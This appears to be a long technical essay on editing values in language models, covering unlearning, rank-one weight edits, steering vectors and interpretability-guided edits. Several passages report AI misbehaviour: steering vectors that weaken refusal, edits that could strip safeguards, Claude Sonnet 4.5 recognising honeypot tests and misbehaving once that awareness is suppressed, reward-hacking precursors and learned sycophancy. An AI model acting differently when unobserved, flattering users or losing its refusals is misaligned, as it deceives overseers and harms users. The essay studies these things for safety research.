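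After unlearning, a model can also recognise correct answers that it can no longer produce. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested RMU, a widely used unlearning method, on 18 subjects. Afterwards, Gemma-2-2B correctly answered only 7 per cent of open questions about the erased subject, but 43 per cent of multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing would average 25 per cent.

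These differences affect whether a user could undo an edit by arguing with the model. Suppose a government has had "dissent" edited out of a chatbot, and a user tries to persuade the chatbot that dissent is valuable.

If the editor changed only the model's attitude to dissent, the user can still reason with it. The model knows what dissent is and can follow the argument that societies need critics, so it may well be persuaded. But its advice might stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found that steering shifted a model's choices between actions but not its abstract judgements. The reverse could happen here, and the model might agree that dissent is valuable but still advise the user to keep quiet at work.

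A user can give a model back knowledge that an editor removed. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical chatbot from which developers have erased every fact about poisonous mushrooms. A user could paste in a document about them and ask questions. The post also argues that deleting facts does not change a model's goals. Similarly, a user could paste in a history of dissident movements, and a model that still valued dissent could reason from it, at least until the conversation ended.

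A user would find it much harder to argue with the model if the concept of dissent had been erased, because the eraser also acts on the user's argument. The user could avoid the word and describe people who publicly say that their rulers are wrong. This might work if the eraser missed that description, or if later layers could use nonlinear traces of the concept. But an edit this thorough would be easy to notice, since the model would also struggle to summarise a judge's dissenting opinion. Erasing the concept of consent would do even clearer damage, because the model could not follow an instruction to obtain someone's consent, even if its developer wanted it to. A controller who hopes to avoid attention would do better to leave the concept and the knowledge alone and change only the model's attitude.

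In every version, the user has to know that something is missing and care enough to argue for it. People who learned about politics mainly from the chatbot might not.

### Rewriting a fact

The best-known early method for editing weights is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It changes a single fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a store of keys and values. The words "Eiffel Tower" produce a characteristic pattern of activations, the key k. Multiplying it by W gives the value v = Wk, which makes the word "Paris" more likely. (This is a value in the database sense, not a moral one.)

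ROME first has to choose a layer. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the editor adds noise to the input until the model loses the answer, then restores the original output of one MLP at a time. The MLP whose restoration best brings back the answer is taken to be where the model stores the fact. The editor then picks a new value v* that leads to the answer "Rome", and replaces W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

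where k* is the key for the Eiffel Tower and C records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The added matrix has rank one, so it changes the output in only one direction, by an amount that depends on how much the incoming key has in common with k*.

Editing one subject also changes what the matrix returns for subjects with similar keys. Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), and the editor wants the matrix to return (0, 1) for it. The edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It returns (0, 1) for the Eiffel Tower as intended, and it still returns (0, 1) for the unrelated key (0, 1). But for the key (0.6, 0.8), perhaps that of another Paris landmark, it now returns (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8).

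MEMIT later extended the approach to thousands of facts by spreading the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts the changes to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. Barez and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT substantially damaged models' general abilities and that newer methods have largely reduced this damage. The forum post on model editing cites work by Hase and colleagues, who found that an edit's success does not seem to depend on whether it is made where the model stores the fact. This finding casts more doubt on the theory behind ROME than on its formula.

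Values do not fit this scheme well. The name "Eiffel Tower" produces a similar key in most sentences, and the tower has only one location. But tradition can be at stake in a wedding, a recipe or a court procedure without anyone mentioning it, and the right response depends on what else is at stake. An editor could make a model complete "Tradition is…" with "unimportant" and perhaps change nothing else.

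### Editing moral conduct in the weights

Researchers have nonetheless used these methods to edit moral behaviour. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), Huang, Tan and colleagues replaced the fact with a scenario and an action. In one scenario, a student discussing who did what in a group project can either give teammates credit, which is the good action, or play down their work. They also edited models' moral judgements of actions. They tried ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning on several open models, and both methods could usually produce the chosen answer, whether good or bad.

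A single edit could also shift a model's answers in many other scenarios, in either direction. But the edited Llama-3-8B scored within about one percentage point of the original on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. A company that checked only general ability before adopting the model would probably miss the edit.

This wide effect is stronger evidence that the edit is powerful than that it is precise. An example about sharing credit doesn't show whether the editor cares about honesty, fairness or modesty. If the edit also changes answers about unrelated dilemmas, it may have moved a broad distinction between good and bad conduct, or it may just have made the model more likely to pick answers that sound bad, which would hardly count as changing a value.

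The labels are another problem. In one scenario that the benchmark classes as highly ambiguous, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak, and refusing is listed as the good action. An editor who used this scenario to make a model more "benevolent" would be writing one side of the euthanasia debate into its weights, possibly without meaning to.

Some methods edit named values more selectively, but they do not necessarily change the weights. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) changes a small number of value-related neurons only while the model is generating text. To make such a change last, an editor has to find weights that produce the same effect.

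### Making steering permanent

For ordinary steering with a fixed dose, changing a bias is enough, and a line of algebra shows why. Suppose the last step of an MLP multiplies its internal activations a by the matrix W and adds the bias b. If the state before the MLP is h, the steered state after it is

(h + Wa + b) + αv = h + Wa + (b + αv)

The left side is the original model with a steering vector, and the right side is a model whose bias is b + αv. Many modern language models have no bias at this point in the network, so the editor has to add one, and the software that runs the model has to support it.

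A bias cannot reproduce ConVA, whose dose varies from state to state and whose gate can switch it off.

An editor can also remove a direction permanently. If v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, replacing W with W − v̂v̂ᵀW and b with b − v̂v̂ᵀb stops the MLP from writing anything along v̂. Doing the same to every component that writes to the residual stream removes the direction from the whole model.

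A bias is as indiscriminate as any fixed dose of steering. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use the steering vector to decide which weights to change instead. For each attention head and each MLP neuron, with output weights W, they add the rank-one matrix

ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ, where k̂ = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖

The vector v̂ confines the change in output to the steering direction. The vector k̂ makes the change largest for inputs that already lead the component to push strongly along that direction, one way or the other. The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the component's average output:

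λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0) / c

The editor chooses the threshold t and the scale c. With t = 0.2 and c = 0.3, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.5 gets λ = −1, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit. The method strengthens components that promote the behaviour, counteracts those that oppose it and leaves the rest unchanged. It needs no training, only examples for the steering vector.

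Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three steering methods at equal performance on unrelated tasks. It beat the strongest of them by 17.2 per cent at refusing harmful requests under attack, by 9.8 per cent at preferring true answers and by 12.2 per cent at shortening the model's reasoning. For refusal and truthfulness, the successful edits mostly changed a few attention heads, while reasoning length required changes to neurons across many layers. This is encouraging for developers who want to strengthen a safeguard, but the same method could also remove one. None of the three behaviours is a contested value, however, and a value such as tradition may not depend on a few components as refusal seems to.

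The features of a sparse autoencoder are supposed to stand for single concepts, which could make them an even better guide. *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning the small model Gemma-3-4B on number theory problems, then trying to keep only the part of the weight change that lay along the autoencoder's number theory features. This discarded about 97 per cent of the change, and the model did not improve significantly in any of seven mathematical subjects.

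The autoencoder was much more useful for deciding where to edit. Lei and colleagues used its features to choose 14 of the model's 34 layers and applied the full weight change to those layers. Accuracy rose from 29.6 to 39.4 per cent in number theory and improved significantly in four other subjects. Applying the change to all 34 layers raised accuracy in number theory to only 30.0 per cent. Most of the gain also disappeared when a slightly stricter threshold excluded three of the chosen layers.

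They conclude that sparse autoencoders should be used for diagnosis and not for editing, but PISCES edits with one and works fairly well. This is probably because PISCES applies the autoencoder to vectors that an MLP adds directly to the residual stream, which are the kind of vector it learned to decompose. The weight changes made by fine-tuning are a different kind of object, and there is no reason to expect them to align with the same features. An editor who wants to change a value therefore can't assume that a feature labelled "fairness" identifies the weights to alter, though it may well indicate the right layers.

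### What further training brings back

Developers and customers often retrain edited models, and erased knowledge tends to return quickly when they do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues retrained their edited models on material about the erased subject. An earlier method, ELM, had reduced Gemma's accuracy on the subject to 15 per cent of the original, and retraining brought it back to 85 per cent. PISCES was more resistant to retraining but did not prevent recovery.

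Suslik and colleagues suspected that earlier methods missed part of the knowledge because they edited only MLPs. A model also stores information in its embeddings, the vectors that represent each word or word fragment before the first layer. Their method, EMBER, removes features related to the subject from the embeddings of relevant words, which make up at most 0.14 per cent of the vocabulary. Combined with an MLP edit, it limited Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy after retraining to 35 per cent, compared with 70 to 76 per cent for earlier methods. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so retraining restored little of the knowledge.

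Retraining on unrelated material can also restore what was erased. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that identify logical clauses, in which researchers can follow individual weights. After erasure, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses moved the weights back along almost exactly the path they had taken during erasure. This suggests that the erasure had only pushed the network slightly out of a stable arrangement, and that almost any training could return it to that arrangement.

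Better unlearning methods can slow the return of erased knowledge. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on a tenth of the material they had unlearned. The models recovered less when the unlearning method had changed each weight matrix as a whole rather than entry by entry, and the best combination stayed close to a model that had never seen the material. Keeping material out of the training data still seems safer than unlearning it later. Barez and colleagues describe a 6.9-billion-weight model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on data from which they had filtered information about biological threats. It remained resistant after 10,000 steps of training on such information. But even a model that lacks the knowledge can find it through a search tool. According to *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), some researchers argue that unlearning alone cannot control what people get a released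 model to produce.

Facts that an editor has written into the weights are also fragile, but much less predictably. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training, most of it on questions unrelated to the edits. In Llama 2, the success rate of 1,000 edits made with AlphaEdit fell from 93 per cent to 50 per cent after training with LoRA, which saves compute by training small add-on matrices, and to 24 per cent after training all the weights. In GPT-J, an older model, the success rate of 1,000 edits made with MEMIT fell only from 99.1 to 98.7 per cent after full training.

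These results concern facts, and edited values might behave differently. Nothing else in a model supports the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but an edited attitude towards authority may fit or conflict with much of what the model learned from human writing. An edit that fits might well last longer. How long an edit lasts also depends on who does the later training. A company that fine-tunes an open model could accidentally weaken the developer's edit, whether it was a safeguard or a political slant. The developer of a closed model controls all later training, and can test for the edit after each round and reapply it.

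## How precise value edits are

A value edit can be precise in one respect and crude in another. An editor who wants to make a model more traditional should check four properties. Specificity is how well the edit changes tradition without changing neighbouring values, such as obedience. Reach is how widely the change holds, including in situations and kinds of question unlike the editor's examples. Side effects are changes to anything besides values, such as the model's competence, its fluency or its refusal of dangerous requests. Control of dose means that a larger α reliably produces more of the value.

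An edit can do well on one of these and badly on another. The moral-foundation vectors of Yu and colleagues gave fine control of dose but also shifted the models' politics. The weight edits of Huang, Tan and colleagues barely changed scores on general benchmarks but altered answers to many unrelated dilemmas. Zhang and colleagues could steer a model's choices but not its abstract judgements, so their steering had limited reach. Specificity and reach also conflict, because the easiest way to affect every situation in which tradition matters is to change something that is active in nearly all situations.

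Researchers leave specificity untested more often than any other property. They usually compare a steered model with the unsteered one and with a model steered by a random vector. If the named behaviour increases only with the real vector, they conclude that the vector controls that behaviour. But a vector labelled "fairness" would pass this test even if it made the model moralise more about everything.

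### Testing a vector against its rival

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a harder test, which compares a value's steering vector with one built in the same way for a competing value. They chose Kantian deontology, under which an act is right or wrong because of the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, under which it is right or wrong because of its effect on overall welfare. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, but they give different reasons, and they disagree when a lie would save a life. Steering a model towards Kantian deontology should therefore produce more Kantian reasons and fewer utilitarian ones.

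Xu and Sun tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They gave each model 64 moral dilemmas and asked for a decision with reasons. They then repeated the request with an instruction that defined one of the two theories and told the model to apply it. They computed vectors for each theory from the difference in activations at layer 20, using averaging, principal component analysis and a probe, and ended up with 48 vectors per model. They set aside eight other dilemmas for the evaluation.

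A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer for both theories. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for using the theory's standard, for applying that standard to the case and for supporting the conclusion with it. Dividing the total by six gives a score between 0 and 1. If K and U are an answer's Kantian and utilitarian scores, and v_K and v_U are the two vectors, then

specificity = ½ [(K under v_K − K under v_U) + (U under v_U − U under v_K)]

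If both vectors raise the Kantian score by 0.2, that effect cancels out. Only a difference between the vectors counts.

Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, which is half of one point on the six-point scale. Because a small experiment can miss a real effect, they did not treat a non-significant result as proof of absence. They classed a vector pair as below this margin only if the upper end of its confidence interval was below 1/12. They also ran the same dilemmas with written instructions as a positive control, to check that the models could tell the theories apart and that the scoring would register the difference.

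Instructions asking for one theory raised its score and lowered the other's. The gap between the two changes averaged 0.74 to 0.98 points, depending on the model and the wording. The vectors moved both scores in almost the same way. In the main experiment, no pair had a gap as large as 1/12 in any model, and the highest upper bound was 0.05.

In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's ordinary answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian deontology and utilitarianism. When the prompt named Kantian deontology, the answer scored 1 for Kantian deontology and 0 for utilitarianism. Steering with either vector left both scores at 0.83, and the two steered answers used nearly the same words.

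Some pairs of answers were exactly the same, so no judge was needed to compare them. At the higher dose this happened in 5 per cent of comparisons in Llama, 8 per cent in OLMo and 31 per cent in Qwen. In Qwen most of the matching answers were also the same as the unsteered one, so the vectors had no effect on them. In Llama and OLMo the vectors had changed the answer in the same way.

Xu and Sun also tested whether the doses were too low. The largest had been between a sixth and a half as long as the activation difference that the instructions produced, so they tried the full length and twice the length, as well as other layers and three layers at once. A few of these settings reached the margin, most of them in OLMo, but none had more than about a sixth of the effect of prompting.

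In the experiment, three vectors also failed to generalize. They had passed a conventional check on four trial dilemmas, each raising the score for its own theory by about 0.1, but in the main test on eight new dilemmas, all three lowered it slightly.

### What the two vectors have in common

The explanation lies in the geometry. Any two vectors can be written as

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s is their average and d is half their difference. Suppose v_K = (4, 1) and v_U = (4, −1). Then s = (4, 0) and d = (0, 1). Each vector has length √17, or about 4.1, so the part specific to one theory is about a quarter of the vector's length. Because s and d are at right angles here, their squared lengths add up to the whole, 16 + 1 = 17. The specific part therefore holds only 1/17 of the squared length, or about 6 per cent. The real vectors were much like this. Their specific parts were 22 to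 28 per cent of their length, and held 5 to 8 per cent of the squared length.

Xu and Sun identify the shared part as a request to apply some unspecified ethical theory. It pointed in much the same direction as the change produced by an instruction to use an unnamed ethical framework, and was much less like the change produced by an irrelevant paragraph of the same length. Vectors for virtue ethics and two forms of contract theory also shared it. Added on its own, it moved all three models towards Kantian reasoning, but the shift was clearly larger than a random vector's only in OLMo. Steering OLMo towards utilitarianism could therefore make it slightly more Kantian.

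Steering doesn't always have this problem. Xu and Sun used the same method to build vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. These had a cosine similarity of 0.2 to 0.5, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for the two moral theories. At twice their natural length, the tone vectors moved answers in opposite directions and had a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28. Rival values are harder to separate because the instructions to adopt them have so much in common.

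One remedy is to discard s and steer only along d. At its natural length, d produced about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no better than a random vector. At four times that length, it produced between 19 and 43 per cent of the effect, compared with at most 13 per cent for a random vector. Steering more strongly than that made the answers incoherent.

Even a perfect direction might not be enough. In another experiment, Xu and Sun replaced the model's state at the last position of the prompt, in every layer, with the state it would have had under the written instruction. The model's next-word prediction then matched its prediction under the instruction, but its full answers barely differed between the two theories. As a model writes, its attention modules keep drawing on the positions that contain the instruction, and an edit to one position doesn't supply that information. Xu and Sun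 did not test trained edits, which might do better.

The evidence covers one pair of theories, in English, in fairly small models. Two further sets of dilemmas brought the total to 32, and the average specificity across all 32 was between 0.001 and 0.021, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of dilemmas. The judging is weaker evidence because, although a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, put each configuration it scored in the same class as the first judge did, the two agreed poorly on how Kantian individual answers were. The scores also measure the reasons a model gives, not the decision it reaches. The geometric finding is the most secure because it doesn't depend on a judge.

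### Vectors that follow the circle of values

A study of Schwartz's values seems to suggest the opposite. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, on opposite sides. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors have the same arrangement. They divided the circle into 20 values, 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts that two values k steps apart have a similarity of cos(18k°). That is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites.

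The researchers built a vector for each value with seven methods. Four methods calculate the vector from differences in activations, for example by subtracting one average from another. The other three search for the vector that makes the desired answer most probable. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the similarities between vectors from the first group had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.51 with the theory's predictions. For the second group, the correlation was at most 0.12, which could be due to chance. Both groups still made the model choose answers that expressed the target value more often, mostly by 9 to 12 percentage points, so an editor who measured only the target value would not have noticed a difference between them.

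Even the best correlation, 0.51, leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained, although the circle also fits human questionnaire data only approximately. The fit improved with model size. For subtracted averages, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the one with 9 billion weights. The fit was weaker in models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind most people use.

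Abootorabi and colleagues then steered the models towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19. Vectors derived from activations tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposed ones, as the theory predicts. With the optimised vectors, this pattern was weak in Qwen and reversed in Llama.

Data preparation explains much of why the vectors reflect the opposition between values here but are interchangeable in the other study. Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of all 20 vectors before comparing them, which removes whatever the values have in common. For example, (4, 1) and (4, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.88, but subtracting their average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are perfect opposites.

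They treat the behavioural results similarly, subtracting the average effect of each steering vector and the average change in each tested value. If steering towards tradition raises conformity by 12 points and self-direction by 8, and the average rise is 10, then subtracting that average gives conformity a gain of 2 points and self-direction a loss of 2. Self-direction, the opposed value, therefore counts as suppressed even though steering raised it by 8 points.

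The tasks also differ. Abootorabi and colleagues had the model choose between two prepared answers, where a slight push can change the choice, while Xu and Sun scored free text for both theories. The two results are therefore compatible. The specific part of a value vector contains information about how values relate, but it can still be too small to control what a model writes when an editor adds the whole vector. Running the competing-target test on tradition and self-direction in free text would show whether the problem is as severe for Schwartz's values as it is for moral theories.

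Even an edit that followed the circle exactly would not be strictly specific, because increasing tradition would also increase conformity. But an editor could at least predict the spillover.

### Fifty behaviours at twenty doses

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering more broadly, on 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. These ranged from punctuation habits to personality traits, deception, character types such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, and impressions of people such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 judged how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages for four of the five categories were:

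| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering is good at shifting dispositions but bad at supplying knowledge. For example, a vector can make a model more neurotic but cannot add knowledge of what Marie Curie discovered. This is fairly encouraging for value editing, because values are mostly dispositions. However, sycophancy, power seeking and a tendency to invent facts were among the easiest behaviours to increase.

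Steering strength was difficult to get right. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, and for most behaviours the score rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell from the start. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted answers. If those averages include the highest strengths, they exaggerate the damage at a well-chosen one. But the best strength differed between behaviours, so an editor has to find it separately for each value.

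The editor also cannot tell in advance which vectors will work. Across the 50 behaviours, how sharply the examples behind a vector differed had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how well the vector steered. Using more examples did help, at least for the vegan character, where it allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

A high average can also hide cases where steering fails. Bas and Novak cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which some behaviours did not respond to steering at any layer or strength, and others moved in the opposite direction from the one intended. Tan and colleagues also found that a steering vector's effect varied widely between inputs and could disappear after a reasonable change to the prompt.

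### A narrow vector with broad effects

The most worrying side effect is a general loss of safety. Researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can cause the same change. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations before and after such fine-tuning, then added it to the original model's activations.

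When steered, all six open models in the study gave coherent answers to many harmful requests unrelated to code. On one of the two benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B went from answering none of these requests to answering 23 per cent of them, slightly more than the fine-tuned model answered. The steered answers also contained less stray code, which made the source of the problem harder to trace.

Cao and colleagues found no comparable increase when they built vectors from fine-tuning on secure code, so the effect was not a general result of adding vectors. But they also review work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that vectors for harmless purposes, such as making a model keep to a required output format, made it easier to talk the model into giving harmful answers.

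In one series of tests, the share of harmful answers rose from almost nothing at the lowest strength to 37 per cent at a moderate one, then fell to zero at the highest, where nearly all of the model's answers were gibberish. Someone who counted only harmful answers might wrongly conclude that the highest strength had made the model safe again.

"Emergent misalignment" may be too strong a name for what this experiment measured. Both benchmarks consist of direct requests for harmful help, so the results mainly show that the vector weakened refusal. Earlier research on fine-tuning distinguished weakened refusal from emergent misalignment, because a misaligned model can volunteer hostile views in open conversation and still refuse harmful requests. Weakened refusal is still a serious problem for anyone editing a model's values. A company that steers its chatbot towards some value should repeat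 its safety tests on the steered model, because its customers are no longer using the model it originally tested.

### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting currently beats steering in most direct comparisons. Xu and Sun cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues on which prompts beat steering across a broad set of concepts, and work by Stolfo and colleagues in which vectors built from instructions had less effect than the instructions themselves. Xu and Sun's own experiment shows the widest gap and bears most directly on contested values. Steering did about as well as prompting on personality traits, and the *Science* team and ConVA's developers reported cases where it did better. Those studies used different goals and prompts of varying quality, so the disagreement is not surprising.

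A well-written prompt is therefore probably the more precise way to make a model argue from a particular moral outlook, but not obviously the better way to make it act on that outlook. Mahajan and colleagues found that giving a model its own ranking of values seldom made its choices match the ranking, and the competing-target test scored only the reasons in an answer. Prompts also have side effects, as xAI found when it changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok.

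### If most neurons have one main job

Editors work with directions because single neurons seemed unreadable. In 2023, Nick Cammarata led an attempt at OpenAI to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, but it succeeded with only 1.7 per cent of them. On 15 October 2026, when he was at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the field had misread the evidence.

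Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata noticed that both contain a V shape, and that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while round shapes have the opposite effect. He thinks neurons usually acquire their odd mixtures during training by extending from one concept to related ones. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself".

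Cammarata then made a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately as "poles". As IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because both the model and the standard changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found one main meaning in about 70 per cent.

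Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still look mixed to him. The definition is loose, since a neuron with one main function may also have several minor ones. By contrast, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought the work might be a major moment in scientific history. Goodfire has promised a technical companion paper, but the 90 per cent figure deserves caution until other researchers can check Goodfire's labels.

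The general idea has some independent support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, so researchers can trace a behaviour to a fairly small set of neurons without first training a second network. The finding doesn't show that each of those neurons has one meaning.

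If Cammarata is right, an editor could inspect individual neurons before changing them. A steering vector for Kantian ethics alters many neurons at once, and the editor learns only afterwards that most of the vector represented a request for moral theory in general. With reliable labels, the editor could tell which neurons respond to any request for moral theory and which respond to duties and universal rules, and alter only the second group. The editor might also foresee some side effects from the labels, for example if one of the chosen neurons helps the model refuse dangerous requests.

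Even if individual neurons were readable, a value as broad as tradition would presumably depend on a very large number of them. Cammarata reports that larger models have narrower neurons, including one that tracks the feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. The forum post *do we need sparsity afterall* reports that changing a handful of neurons, sometimes about five, flipped some decisions. More distributed behaviours, such as refusal, required changing many more neurons, and the individual effects then stopped adding up because the method predicts each neuron's influence only for small changes.

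An editor who knows what activates a neuron also can't rely on that label to predict what forcing the neuron on will do. The *Neuron Persona Library* records an experiment in which researchers pushed each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. So many neurons are unlikely to have identity as their main function.

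Nanda also worries that a neuron that is harmless alone, such as one that detects pointed objects, might form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with another, such as one that represents socks. A value could also depend on a combination of neurons, in which case an editor could understand every neuron on the list and still not know what changing them together would do.

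## The case that value editing prevents misalignment

Steering vectors are a poor way to make a model argue like a Kantian, but preventing misalignment may require less precision. A developer who wants a model to stop cheating can put up with some spillover into neighbouring values. The case for value editing as protection rests on four premises:

1. A dangerous disposition leaves a signature in the model's activations.
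2. Researchers can find that signature before the disposition does serious harm.
3. An edit guided by the signature removes the disposition, and not just the symptom that researchers happened to measure.
4. The model does not route around the edit by rebuilding the disposition in a form that the edit and the researchers' probes miss.

If one of these fails, editing may still be useful, for example for testing a model, but a developer could not treat a successful edit as proof that the model is safe.

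### Switching off a model's sense of being tested

Anthropic tests its models with honeypots, which are staged situations that tempt a model into blackmail, sabotage or similar misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, appeared to have stopped misbehaving in them, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training. The same features responded to emails designed to trick the model into blackmail.

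Anthropic's interpretability researchers built a steering vector for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers the effects on both honeypots and multi-turn audits. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to roughly 8 per cent, and that the steering only partly suppressed the awareness. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

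This is good evidence that a safety-relevant state can have a signature and researchers can find it in a leading commercial model. However, the signature was for recognising a test, which is closer to a belief than to a value, and the edit made the model behave worse. The edit was useful as a diagnostic, because without it Anthropic might have taken the score of 0 per cent at face value.

The 8 per cent may reflect how Sonnet 4.5 would behave when it believed a situation was real, or the steering vector may have damaged the model's safeguards, as the vectors of Cao and colleagues did in other models. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. One check is to steer with equally large vectors for unrelated concepts and see whether misconduct rises as much.

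The need for such tests has since grown. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Looking for the disposition itself

Some evidence suggests that cheating also has precursors inside a model. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied models learning to code with rewards that they could exploit. They used probes, concept vectors and other measures to track a model's ability to predict what the grader would accept and to reason about how that differed from a correct solution. They describe this ability as a learned precursor to reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task.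 However, a model that can spot loopholes does not necessarily tend to use them, and a good software tester needs the same ability.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts, shows why looking inside a model can help when looking at its training data does not. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied it at Goodfire in OLMo 3, a family of open models. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, they asked the model factual multiple-choice questions, told it that its answer was wrong and counted how often it gave in. It gave in much more often after preference training, although an AI judge labelled fewer than 1 per cent of the training examples as sycophantic. The preferred answers mostly came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model, and the large one was more than ten times as sycophantic. OLMo seems to have learned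 this difference even though no single answer made it obvious. Filtering the data barely helped, but the researchers could still find a direction for sycophancy in the model's activations.

They had to know that they were looking for sycophancy. An experiment with chest X-rays partly addresses this problem. An image model had learned to detect the drain used to treat a collapsed lung instead of the collapse itself. Fel and colleagues had an AI agent inspect the model's features and score how likely each was to be a misleading clue, without telling it about drains. Training the model to ignore the flagged features worked at least as well as training it on balanced data. This is encouraging, but the agent knew what evidence of a collapsed lung looks like, and nobody has an equally good picture of every way an advanced AI system could go wrong.

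### Preventing a trait during training

A developer can also use a steering vector to stop a trait from developing. Chen and colleagues introduced this technique in 2025 using persona vectors, their name for steering vectors for character traits. The developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains, then removes it afterwards.

A toy example shows why this can work. Let a be the amount of sycophancy in the model's state, and suppose the training data give the loss (2 − a)². If the model starts at a = 0, training will change its weights until a = 2. If the developer instead adds the 2 with a steering vector during training, the loss is already zero and the weights don't change. When the developer removes the vector, a returns to 0. In a real model, the vector has to supply the trait without also supplying the useful things the model should learn from the same data.

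Fel and colleagues tried this on OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights, and it did moderately well. Their own method, a penalty for relying on the concept, did better. If z is the model's activation, v the sycophancy direction with length 1, and s the score by which the model prefers one answer to another, the method computes

ν = (∇s · v)(z · v)

and adds a multiple of ν² to the training loss. The first factor measures how much the preference would change if sycophancy increased slightly, and the second measures how much sycophancy is present. If these are 0.5 and 3, then ν = 1.5 and ν² = 2.25.

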